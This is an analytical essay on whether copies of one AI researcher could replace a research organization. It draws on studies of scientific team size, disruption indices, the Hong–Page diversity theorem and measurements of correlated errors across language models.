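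people needed = *K* / *L*

where *K* is the knowledge that a problem requires and *L* is what one person can learn before starting work. If *K* grows from 20 years of study to 30 and nobody can spend more than ten years learning, the team grows from two people to three.

*Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* lists several trends that fit this account: people make their first or greatest inventions later in life, fewer solo inventors hold patents in several fields, and papers cite more earlier work. Teams also grew in mathematics and economics, where research doesn't require large equipment. But cheaper communication and looser authorship rules could explain part of that growth.

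How far apart the individual and organization thresholds are depends heavily on why scientists work in teams. If they do so because one person can't know enough, an AI that has learned every relevant field may need few colleagues, and the two thresholds could be close together. If they do so to divide the labor, the AI still needs enough copies, or enough speed, to get through the work. If colleagues are useful mainly because they catch errors, copies that share the same blind spots would be poor replacements, however much they know.

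### What happened to teams when AI arrived

Scientists' own use of AI offers a partial test. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) analyzed over 300 million works in 26 fields and found that the long decline in solo authorship stopped or partly reversed around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In 23 fields, the trend among peer-reviewed papers turned upward relative to its earlier course. The change was generally stronger in fields where coauthors mostly write, code or run statistics, and absent in chemistry and physics, which depend on laboratories and instruments.

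Authors who published alone after 2022 covered a 23% narrower range of content than those who published with others, and leaned toward computational topics. Both groups stayed about equally close to their earlier collaborative work. If AI had mainly relieved the burden of knowledge, solo authors should have covered a wider range. AI seems to have replaced coauthors' labor more than their expertise, at least in papers published by 2025, when models were much weaker than they are now.

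This evidence is indirect because Matsui did not observe who used AI. In journals and other outlets that the database covered continuously, solo authorship kept falling, but much more slowly. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) describes conflicting results from other researchers. Some link AI to smaller teams, while others link it to a shift of resources toward larger ones.

Both could be right. Fourie, in *AI and the Research Team*, a 2026 working paper, models a laboratory in which a leader supplies judgment and the staff carry out the work. AI does some of the staff's tasks, but it also makes research cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it. If AI can eventually do all of the staff's tasks, the number of human staff peaks when AI's share reaches

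*s*\* = (*β* − *r*) / (*β*(1 − *r*))

Here *β* measures how much output depends on carrying out the work rather than on the leader's judgment, and *r* is the cost of an AI doing a task divided by the cost of a person doing it. With Fourie's benchmark values, *β* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1, staff size peaks when AI does about 93% of the tasks. Solving the model with these values gives a staff 2.2 times its original size when AI does half the tasks and 6.5 times at the peak. The staff then shrinks to zero as AI takes over the remaining tasks.

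So an AI company that is still hiring researchers might be close to not needing most of them. But the model always keeps a human leader, so it can't show whether AI could run the laboratory. It also has little empirical support so far. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 2025 and found no detectable difference in team size between those whose work was more exposed to AI and those less exposed. That may be because few of these researchers used AI heavily yet. In one survey from early 2026, only 20% of quantitative social scientists regularly used coding agents.

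Having AI do the reading may also have a drawback. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, model an AI that condenses existing knowledge for human researchers. This lightens their burden, but the AI may filter out details that later prove important. In the model, faster AI progress can slow innovation when the amount of knowledge is intermediate. An AI researcher might avoid this problem if it read everything itself instead of relying on summaries.

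### Large teams, small teams and disruption

Citation counts don't distinguish papers that open a new line of research from papers that refine an existing one. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) tried to separate these two kinds of work across more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. The study was published in *Nature* in 2019 and became one of the most cited findings about scientific teams.

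They used the disruption index, which depends on whether later work cites a paper together with its sources or instead of them:

*D* = (*N*F − *N*B) / (*N*F + *N*B + *N*R)

*N*F is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references, *N*B is the number that cite both, and *N*R is the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1, for a paper that only develops earlier work, to 1, for one that completely displaces it.

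Suppose a new paper has one reference. Five later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both, and three cite only the reference. Then *D* = (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3, so the new paper is mildly disruptive.

Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell steadily as teams grew. As team size rose from one to fifty, the average disruption ranking fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo papers were 72% more likely than papers by five-person teams to be among the most disruptive 5%. Larger teams tended to build on newer and more popular work than small teams did. About two-thirds of the effect remained when the researchers compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes, so differences in who joins large teams don't fully explain it.

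Funding may matter as much as team size. Small teams that acknowledged grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because they had to follow an approved proposal. The result is also hard to apply to AI, because the consistent exceptions were fields such as engineering and computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, as they do in AI. The data on papers covered only journals, so they missed much of the work in these fields.

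### The dispute over the index

The index is sensitive to how many references a paper has. Suppose the paper in the example had also cited a famous article. Of the five later papers that cited the new paper but none of its original references, three also cite the famous article, as do 90 papers on other subjects. *N*F is now 2, *N*B is 5 and *N*R is 93, so *D* = (2 − 5)/100 = −0.03. The extra reference has changed the paper's score from disruptive to very slightly developmental, although its content and influence are the same.

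Reference lists have grown along with teams. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that articles in *Nature* averaged seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. After controlling for the number of references and citations across 7.8 million articles, the researchers found that team size had a tiny effect on the index, and that the effect became positive at eight or more authors. They also noted that most papers score close to zero, so a very small change in the index can move a paper far up or down the rankings that Wu and colleagues used.

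Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that the critics had counted citations for only five years, while the influence of small teams often takes a decade to appear. Using the critics' statistical model, they reproduced the positive effect of team size on the disruption index when they counted five years of citations, but found a negative effect when they counted ten years or more.

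In *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, Huang and Xie (2026) randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as short as those of solo authors. With the shortened lists, disruption rose with team size whether they counted citations for two years or thirty. They also proposed a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index is also better at identifying prizewinning work. A Nobel-winning paper outscores a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98% of the time on the new index and 73% on the old one.

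The same month, *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) showed that the new index has its own bias. A paper's score against one reference can be negative only if more than half of the work that cites the paper also cites that reference. If the paper has 1,000 citations and the reference has 100, the lowest possible score is (1,000 − 200)/1,000 = 0.8. Most papers cite many rarely cited works, so a highly cited paper gets a high average score almost regardless of whether it developed existing work. The old index gave negative scores to 107 of 511 Nobel-winning papers, and the new one gave positive scores to 106 of those 107. One of them plainly developed an existing discovery, because it reported Bose–Einstein condensation, an unusual state of very cold matter, in sodium shortly after another group had achieved it in rubidium.

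The new index therefore seems better at identifying important papers than at distinguishing kinds of importance. Lin and colleagues also compared papers whose reference lists were equally long and found that teams still wrote more of the most strongly developmental ones. This supports half of the original claim, but it doesn't show that small teams write more of the most disruptive papers, since large teams could produce more of both extremes.

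Database errors also distort the scores. An entry with no recorded references automatically scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that such entries explain a separate 2023 finding that science has become less disruptive over time. They checked a random sample of these papers and found that 93% did have references in the original document. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), who had reported the decline, replied that it remains even with their critics' data and exclusions.

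*Nature* published both sides in August 2026. According to VUB, the Brussels university that led the critique, almost the entire decline disappears after correction. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, countered that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample were non-research items such as editorials, obituaries and children's books. Such errors can also distort comparisons of team size because solo works tend to have very short reference lists, so Huang and Xie excluded works with fewer than five references.

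This literature is too weak to support either the claim that AI breakthroughs need a large group or the claim that a small one is enough. Whether the effect of team size is positive or negative depends on the index used, and the effect may be small in either direction. Author lists also measure teams rather than organizations. A laboratory of 4,000 people can divide itself into hundreds of small teams, and so could a laboratory of AI copies.

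### Weak members and stars

*Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2019) used 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents to estimate a citation index for each person and compare it with the impact of that person's teams. Teams had a large advantage over solo work, but the advantage shrank as the gap between members' indices grew. A team's impact was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' indices, which is closer to the weakest member's index than the ordinary average is.

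If one researcher has an index of 10 and another has an index of 2, their ordinary average is 6, but their harmonic mean is

2 / (1/10 + 1/2) ≈ 3.3.

Two researchers who both have an index of 10 have a harmonic mean of 10. If skill works the same way, this supports the view that matching one top researcher is enough. No human laboratory can fill every position with its best researcher, but a company with an AI that good could do so by copying it. But if the AI were superb at most of the work and poor at one essential part, that weakness would limit it as a weak member limits a team.

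Citation indices do not measure skill, however. A famous scientist may put little time into a paper with a student, and that paper would then do worse than one written with an equally prominent colleague, even if the student did nothing wrong. The finding is also about small groups of authors, so it gives little reason to conclude that the weakest of a thousand employees determines how fast a company works.

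Scientists' deaths provide better evidence about what individuals contribute, because their colleagues don't choose when they happen. In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. Their coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover. It fell more for coauthors who worked on closely related topics, while working in the same place made less difference. This suggests that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas rather than help from someone nearby.

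A star has many coauthors, so a 5–8% loss for each adds up. If 50 coauthors each lose 6% of their output, the combined loss equals the output of three researchers, in addition to the star's own work. Still, the coauthors kept more than 90% of their output. By this measure, one exceptional scientist contributes as much as several ordinary ones, but less than a whole institute.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Christian Fons-Rosen found that a star's death can also help a field. They studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists. After a star died, the star's collaborators published less in the subfield, but people who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and a disproportionate number of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the star while he or she was alive.

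Copies of one AI could have a similar effect on a much larger scale. If the same model chose the research directions for every team in a company, its good ideas would reach all of them, but the teams would also share its reasons for rejecting an approach that might have worked.

### Diversity of people and diversity of ideas

The claim that diverse teams do better science rests on several different measurements. In *The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration* (2018), Bedoor AlShebli, Talal Rahwan and Wei Lee Woon compared diversity in ethnicity, age, gender, discipline and affiliation across more than nine million papers. Ethnic diversity, which they inferred from authors' names, had the strongest association with citations. Papers by ethnically diverse teams had about 11% more impact than comparable papers by less diverse teams.

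Yang Yang and colleagues, in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas* (2022), studied 6.6 million medical papers. Mixed-gender teams wrote more novel and more highly cited papers than single-gender teams of the same size. Among teams of six or more, the most gender-balanced were about 9% more likely than the base rate to publish a novel paper and about 15% more likely to publish a highly cited one.

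Neither study measured how people think. Two researchers of different ethnicities may have learned the same methods from the same supervisor, while two brothers may approach a problem in completely different ways if one is a chemist and the other an economist. A team from several countries may also receive more citations because more people know its members, and a group that can recruit widely is likely to be strong already. These results are therefore weak evidence about cognitive diversity, which is the kind that matters in mathematical models of diversity and ability. They also can't be applied to AI copies, which have no ethnicity or gender.

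*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013) examined the reference lists of 17.9 million papers and measured how often each pair of cited journals appeared together compared with chance. Papers that cited mostly conventional pairs but included a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to become highly cited. Teams were about 38% more likely than solo authors to add unusual combinations to familiar material.

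Wu and colleagues found a limit to this advantage. The tendency to combine distant fields leveled off at eight to ten authors and then fell, until very large teams combined them less often than solo authors did. They concluded that a few people drawing on their own experience are more likely to connect distant ideas than a large group is. This favors a single AI with wide knowledge, which could connect chemistry and economics without bringing specialists together. It may not look for such connections, however, and the people who began to write alone after 2022 mostly stayed close to what they already knew.

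### How many people a frontier model takes

The author lists of well-known AI papers show how the scale of the work has grown. The 2012 AlexNet paper had three authors, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer had eight, and OpenAI's 2020 paper on the language model GPT-3 had 31. Google's 2023 report on the first Gemini models listed about 1,350 people, and its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 listed more than 3,000.

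These numbers overstate how many researchers a model needs. Google credited people who worked on data, chips, safety testing and products, some of whom may have spent only a few weeks on the project. The Chinese company DeepSeek listed about 200 people on its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a model that competed with the leading American ones. A list of 3,000 therefore partly reflects the company's size and its rules about credit. But even 200 people is far more than one top researcher, and DeepSeek also relied on published methods and other companies' chips.

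Papers that introduced a method have fewer authors than reports on finished systems. Eight people invented the transformer, but it took hundreds to turn it into a leading model. An AI that matched the best of those eight might find the next such idea on its own, but it would still need many copies of itself to turn that idea into a leading model.

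## Models that set diversity against ability

An AI company that staffed its laboratory with copies of one excellent AI researcher would have a very able workforce with little cognitive diversity. We can't learn from publication records how much the lack of diversity would matter, because they list who worked together but not how each person thought. Mathematical models avoid this problem by specifying exactly how each member of a group searches for answers. In the best-known model, from *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (Hong and Page, 2004), a random group of searchers did better than a group of the best ones. Hong and Page concluded that "diversity trumps ability".

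### Searching a ring

The problem in this model is a ring of 2,000 numbered positions, each with a random value between 0 and 100. The positions could stand for possible engine designs and the values for their efficiency. A searcher is an ordered list of three different step sizes, each between 1 and 12, so there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible searchers. The one with the list (1, 4, 11) works as follows:

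1. Start at some position on the ring.
2. Check the position one step clockwise. If its value is higher, move there. Otherwise, stay.
3. Do the same with a step of 4, then a step of 11, then a step of 1 again, and keep cycling through the list.
4. Stop when three checks in a row have failed to find a higher value.

A searcher's score is the average value at which it stops across all 2,000 starting positions. Groups search in relay. The first member searches until it gets stuck, the second starts from that position, and the members keep taking turns in order until none can find an improvement. The group's score is also an average over all starting positions.

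Hong and Page scored every possible searcher, formed one group from the best and another at random, and averaged the results over 50 trials. They also tried larger groups and longer steps.

| Size of each group | Largest possible step | Score of the best searchers | Score of random searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The group of the best searchers did worse than the random group because its members were too similar. With groups of ten and steps of up to 12, any two members' lists differed in 71% of their places on average in the best group, compared with 91% in the random group. Searchers with similar lists tend to get stuck at the same positions, so they can't help each other much.

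The differences in ability were very small, however. In one typical run, the best of all the searchers scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. The ten best averaged 87.1 alone and the ten random ones 85.6, a difference of only 1.5 points. Working in relay raised the random group's score by about nine points and the best group's by about six. A top AI researcher may be far better than a median one, and we can't tell from this experiment whether diversity could make up for a gap of that size.

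### A ring small enough to check by hand

The same thing can happen on a ring of six positions, where each searcher has only one step size. The values at positions 1 to 6 are 50, 40, 60, 20, 30 and 10. The table gives the value at which each searcher stops.

| Starting position | Its value | Step 3 alone | Step 1 alone | Step 2 alone | Steps 1 and 2 in relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
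| 2 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 10 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| **Average** | **35** | **50** | **46.7** | **46.7** | **60** |

The step-3 searcher is the best individual. Two copies of it average 50, the same as one, because the second starts where the first got stuck and gets stuck there too.

The other two are worse individually but always reach the highest value together. For example, from position 4, the step-1 searcher moves to position 5, where the value is 30, and gets stuck. The step-2 searcher takes over and moves to position 1 and then to position 3, where the value is 60.

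Replacing either of these two with the best searcher would make the pair worse. Steps 2 and 3 average 53.3 together, and steps 1 and 3 average 56.7. How much a searcher adds to a group depends on where the other members get stuck, which its individual score doesn't measure.

### The theorem

Hong and Page also proved a theorem that they offered as an explanation of the experiment. It is about a set of searchers that meets four conditions:

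- No searcher ever moves to a worse solution, and a searcher that has stopped gains nothing by trying again.
- The problem is difficult, meaning that no searcher finds the best solution from every starting point.
- The searchers are diverse, meaning that for every solution except the best one, at least one searcher can improve on it.
- One searcher has a higher average score than any of the others.

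Searchers are then drawn at random from this set, with replacement. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ < *N* such that a group of *N*₁ randomly drawn searchers outperforms a group made up of the best *N*₁ from another *N* randomly drawn searchers.

The proof has two parts. As a random group grows, it eventually includes, for every solution except the best one, someone who can improve on it, so the group always finds the best one. If *N* is large enough, the single best searcher appears at least *N*₁ times, so the "best" group consists entirely of copies of it. Together these copies do no better than one alone, which by the second condition sometimes fails to find the best solution.

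Hong and Page acknowledge that the group of the best searchers ends up with identical members. They call this an artifact of the simplified version of their theorem, which allows only a finite number of solutions. In the general version, the best searchers become similar rather than identical.

### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. The assumptions already imply that all the searchers together always succeed, that the best one alone sometimes fails, and that extra copies of the best one don't help. It follows immediately that the whole set beats any number of copies of the best searcher.

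Thompson illustrates this with six searchers, one for each face of a die, where searcher 1 is the best. The random group comes from 50 throws of the die, and the chance that it includes all six searchers is about 99.9%. The best group is the best 50 searchers from 10,000 throws. Searcher 1 will come up about 1,700 times in those throws, so all 50 will almost certainly be copies of searcher 1. It is unsurprising that the random group wins, because it contains searcher 1 plus five others who can help when searcher 1 gets stuck.

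The theorem was also false as Hong and Page stated it. If two solutions have the same value, a searcher could satisfy the diversity condition by moving from one to the other without improving anything. Assuming that no two solutions have equal values fixes this. According to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019), Page replied in 2015 that the problem is easy to work around, and his 2007 book already included a sufficient assumption.

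More seriously, the theorem doesn't apply to the experiment it was supposed to explain. Suppose the largest step is 20. Every searcher gets stuck at the position with the second-highest value unless the highest value is at most 20 positions ahead. On a random ring of 2,000 positions, the chance of that is 20/1,999, or about 1%. So the diversity condition fails on about 99% of rings, yet the random group usually wins.

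Thompson suggested that the random group won because of its randomness, not its diversity. To test this, she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. But that measure compares lists place by place, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although they contain the same steps. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that by other measures of diversity, diverse groups clearly beat random ones. Grim and colleagues, including Singer, found that groups built to cover as many different step sizes as possible did significantly better than random groups. This seems to answer Thompson's objection.

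Some political theorists use the theorem to argue that including everyone in decisions works better than leaving them to experts. Daniel Kuehn's 2017 reply addressed this use, and according to Grim and colleagues, it showed that the rest of Thompson's criticism does little damage to it.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, disagrees and shows that the theorem's main conclusion needs neither probability nor copies of searchers. The best searcher gets stuck somewhere, and by assumption another searcher can improve on the solution there, so the two together beat the best one alone. Hong and Page started by asking whether a company should hire the 20 applicants with the highest scores or 20 random ones. The theorem instead compares one excellent searcher with a group that usually includes that same searcher.

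The result also depends on having only one best searcher. Romaniega gives an example in which two searchers tie for best and each can improve on the solutions where the other gets stuck. The group of best searchers then includes both and always finds the best solution, so no other group can beat it. The example also disproves Hong and Page's claim that ties are impossible if every solution has a different value and every starting point is equally likely.

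Romaniega also proves a theorem with the opposite conclusion. The theorem assumes that group members can disagree and undo one another's progress. It shows that a group of fairly similar members who never make a solution worse does better than a more diverse group whose members are slightly less able. Romaniega claims only that these assumptions are at least as plausible as the original ones, not that the theorem describes real groups.

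The criticisms of the theorem seem right, and the theorem gives almost no reason to believe that diverse groups are better in practice. The experiment holds up better, and it shows that diversity can beat ability, at least on problems like the one it used. When Grim and colleagues repeated it with groups of nine on 1,000 random rings, the random group averaged 94.82 and the best group 92.53, and the random group won 97.6% of the time.

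### Copies that can't help each other

Thompson objected that no employer can hire 50 people from six applicants, because people can't be cloned. An AI company can fill 50 positions with copies of six models. If copies of one AI behaved identically, and each took over where the last one got stuck, they would fit the theorem's assumption exactly, and a million of them would do no better than one.

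Romaniega asks whether someone who has a very hard mathematical problem and can create copies of Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, should create one or a hundred. Under the theorem's assumptions, the other 99 would be useless. Romaniega considers two other assumptions more realistic, and the proof fails under either. One is that a copy continuing another's work might improve it, just as one person might with more time. The other is that copies could divide the work among themselves.

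Identical copies can help if they start in different places. On the six-position ring, the step-3 searcher reaches 60 from two of the six starting positions. If two copies start at independent random positions and only the better result counts, they average 54.4 instead of 50. At least one of ten copies reaches 60 about 98% of the time. On the full ring, 2,000 copies could check one position each and be certain to find the highest value. Thompson points out that checking every position is the best method for this problem anyway.

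Adding more copies of a searcher can therefore make up for a lack of diversity when there are few possibilities and each is easy to check. But ten copies of the best searcher were still slightly less reliable than two different mediocre ones. AI research has far too many possible ideas to try them all, and some tests occupy thousands of chips, so using more copies to make up for a lack of diversity would be expensive.

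### When ability wins

On a random ring, the values at nearby positions are unrelated, and a list of steps that works well on one ring is no more likely than any other to work well on the next. Grim and colleagues found that all nine of the best searchers on one ring used steps of 4 and 12, while none of the nine best on the next ring used either. These searchers might be better described as the luckiest than as the best. Real experts are usually good at many similar problems, so the experiment doesn't really compare diverse groups with experts.

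To model expertise, Grim and colleagues made the rings smoother. They gave random values only to some positions and connected those values with straight lines. They called the average distance between these positions the smoothing factor. On smoother rings, a searcher that did well on one ring tended to do well on others. The best lists nearly always included a step of 1, which climbs to the top of any slope, and usually a step of 12, which has the best chance of jumping across a valley.

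With steps of up to 12, random groups scored higher than groups of the best searchers when the smoothing factor was below 4, and lower when it was above 4. The best searchers' advantage above 4 was small but consistent. At a smoothing factor of 6, their groups averaged 0.760 out of a possible 1, and the random groups averaged 0.756.

Several other changes to the model affected who won:

- **More methods to choose from.** At a smoothing factor of 8, random groups took the lead again once the largest possible step reached 24. As a rough rule, they won when the largest step was at least three times the smoothing factor.
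- **Working at the same time.** Suppose that all members search from the same position at once, and the best position that any of them finds becomes the next starting point for everyone. This "tournament" helped random groups a lot compared with the relay.
- **Group size.** Larger groups favored random members and smaller groups favored the best ones.
- **Mixed groups.** Groups that combined top searchers with random ones often did better than either kind alone.

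AI research is probably more like a smooth ring than a random one in at least one respect. If research taste is a real skill, someone who chooses good experiments for one AI model should tend to choose good ones for the next, which can't happen on a random ring. This favors the view that AI only has to match one top researcher. But AI research also has a very large number of possible methods, and many people can work on it at once. Both of these favor diversity in the ring model. Nobody has measured how smooth AI research is, so we can't tell from the ring model which effect is larger.

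Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated and analyzed Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that the models give no reliable evidence of whether or when diversity beats ability. Grim and colleagues are less critical and still think the models can suggest ideas worth testing on real groups.

*When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) summarizes earlier research, which suggests that whether diversity or individual ability matters more depends on the task. Diversity has mattered more when groups estimate a quantity, while ability has tended to matter more on difficult technical or mathematical problems. Which matters more for creative problem solving is often unclear. AI research involves all three kinds of task.

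Singer and Garzino Demo's *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) nevertheless applies the Hong–Page result directly to AI. They argue that breakthroughs should come from diverse teams of AI agents rather than a single superintelligent one, because the advantages of diversity come from the structure of difficult problems, not from anything specifically human. They also think it is very hard for one researcher to be both careful and bold, whereas a group can include members of each kind.

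The last point is plausible, and developers could presumably instruct some copies to be cautious and others to be adventurous. But Singer and Garzino Demo go too far when they write that Hong and Page proved that diverse groups "can be expected to outperform expert groups" on sufficiently difficult problems. In earlier work with Grim, Singer found that groups of experts often do better, and warned against reading Hong and Page's result so broadly.

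### Keeping disagreement alive

A group can begin with many different ideas and lose them by communicating too much. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this in models published in 2007 and 2010. In the basic version, scientists choose repeatedly between two methods without knowing which is better. Each uses the method that currently looks better and sees their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a few unlucky early results can lead the whole community to abandon the better method. Nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. Communities with fewer connections take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the better method.

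Suppose, with invented figures, that an early test of a good idea has a 30% chance of giving a misleadingly bad result. If ten laboratories rely on the same test, there is a 30% chance that all of them will drop the idea. If each runs its own test without hearing about the others, the chance that all ten drop it is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. Separate testing requires nine extra tests, and laboratories that get bad results will be slower to learn that the idea works.

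Singer and Garzino Demo give the example of stomach ulcers, which doctors long blamed on excess acid. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on the bacterial explanation nearly stopped. A few researchers kept pursuing the idea, and in the 1980s it turned out to be correct.

Whether less communication helps depends on the task and on how people differ. *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024) notes that in earlier studies, having fewer connections helped especially when the task was complex. In simulations, Gomez and Lazer (2019, *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*) found that groups did best when people of different abilities were mixed together, and did best in the long run when people with similar knowledge were kept together, because this preserved the differences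 between parts of the network.

These results count against having AI copies pool everything they learn, which Bostrom and Forethought saw as an advantage. Such copies would duplicate very little work, but they would be the most tightly connected research community possible, so one misleading result could affect all of them at once. A company could avoid this by keeping some teams of copies separate for a few months, but that would help only if the teams came to different conclusions, for example because they saw different experimental results.

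### How many independent opinions a group is worth

The ring models are about searching for a solution. For pooled estimates, a simple formula shows how much correlated errors reduce the value of a large group. Suppose that *n* researchers each estimate how much a new training method will improve a model, and the company takes the average. Each estimate has an error with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two researchers have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the error in the average is then

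*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*.

If the errors of *m* researchers were independent, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent researchers:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

| Correlation between errors | 10 members are worth | 1,000 members are worth | 1,000,000 members are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
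| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation between members is *ρ*, a group of any size is worth at most 1/*ρ* independent members. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand or even a million members are worth about two independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to notice in a small group, sets a limit of 100. Researchers can estimate *ρ* for AI by measuring how often models make the same mistakes.

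Ability can make up for some lack of diversity. Suppose that ten human researchers have errors that correlate at 0.1, making them equivalent to 5.3 independent people, while a million AI copies have errors that correlate at 0.5, making them equivalent to two independent copies. If each copy is only as accurate as each human, the ten humans produce the better estimate. The copies do better if their individual error variance is less than 2/5.3, or 38%, of the humans'. Their typical error, which is the square root of the variance, would then be at least about 38% smaller.

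The formula leaves out what a research group can do besides average opinions. Members can argue and correct one another, or give more weight to whoever has the best record. When answers are easy to check, the group can use a correct one. An experiment can reveal an error that every member shares.

The formula's most important omission is division of labor. A thousand copies working on different bugs or experiments will get about a thousand times as much done as one copy, even if they would all make the same mistakes. The formula applies when they all judge the same question, such as which research direction to pursue. At a correlation of 0.5, a laboratory of a thousand copies would have the labor of a thousand researchers but only about two researchers' worth of independent judgment about how to use it.

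## Whether many copies of one AI work like a research team

To replace a laboratory, AI copies must be cheap to run and must work together at least as well as people do. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested the second condition by measuring how similar AI systems' answers are and by comparing teams of AI agents with single agents. Most of these studies used models much weaker than the best models of late 2026, on tasks that take minutes or hours rather than the months a research project takes.

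### How alike the answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked more than 70 language models 100 open-ended questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each model. They scored pairs of answers for similarity in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success.

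These scores exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that the original study used pairs of answers to unrelated questions as its baseline, and these score about 0.11. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they score about 0.7 even if their ideas are completely different, as when one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do repeat themselves, but less than the raw scores suggest. Neither study compared the models with people, who also often describe time as a river.

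Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to get more variety by rewording the request, for example by telling the model it was a poet who avoids clichés. Such instructions seem to change the wording of the answers more than the ideas. Excluding answers that fitted no single idea, the best rewordings reduced the share of answers using the most common idea from 48% to about 34%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance.

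Jiang and colleagues suggest that changes to training might do more, but they didn't test any. Some training makes the problem worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on AI-written code in which models fine-tuned on human feedback produced less varied code than other models.

### Shared mistakes

Copies that make the same mistakes are a bigger problem for a laboratory than copies that phrase things alike. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, because when the key is wrong, two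 good models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake.

To find out how many independent opinions such a group is worth, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Putting this into the formula for the effective number of independent members gives

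*m* = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The formula assumes that every pair of models is equally correlated and that every vote counts equally. Kohli checked the first assumption with a method that doesn't need it and got almost the same number. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

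An answer was scored as correct here if most of 100 people had chosen it. If all nine models read an ambiguous sentence in a sensible way that most of those people rejected, their answers are counted as nine correlated errors. Kohli's figures for human annotators are higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on three sets of questions, but the comparison favors the humans because a mistake that most people share is scored as correct.

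*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.206 among ten AI judges. The figures most relevant to copies of one AI come from *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), which reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from the same model.

| Group | Correlation | Most independent members it can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ten AI judges (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.206 | 4.9 |
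| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.391 | 2.6 |
| Answers from one model, lowest figure (*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*) | 0.53 | 1.9 |
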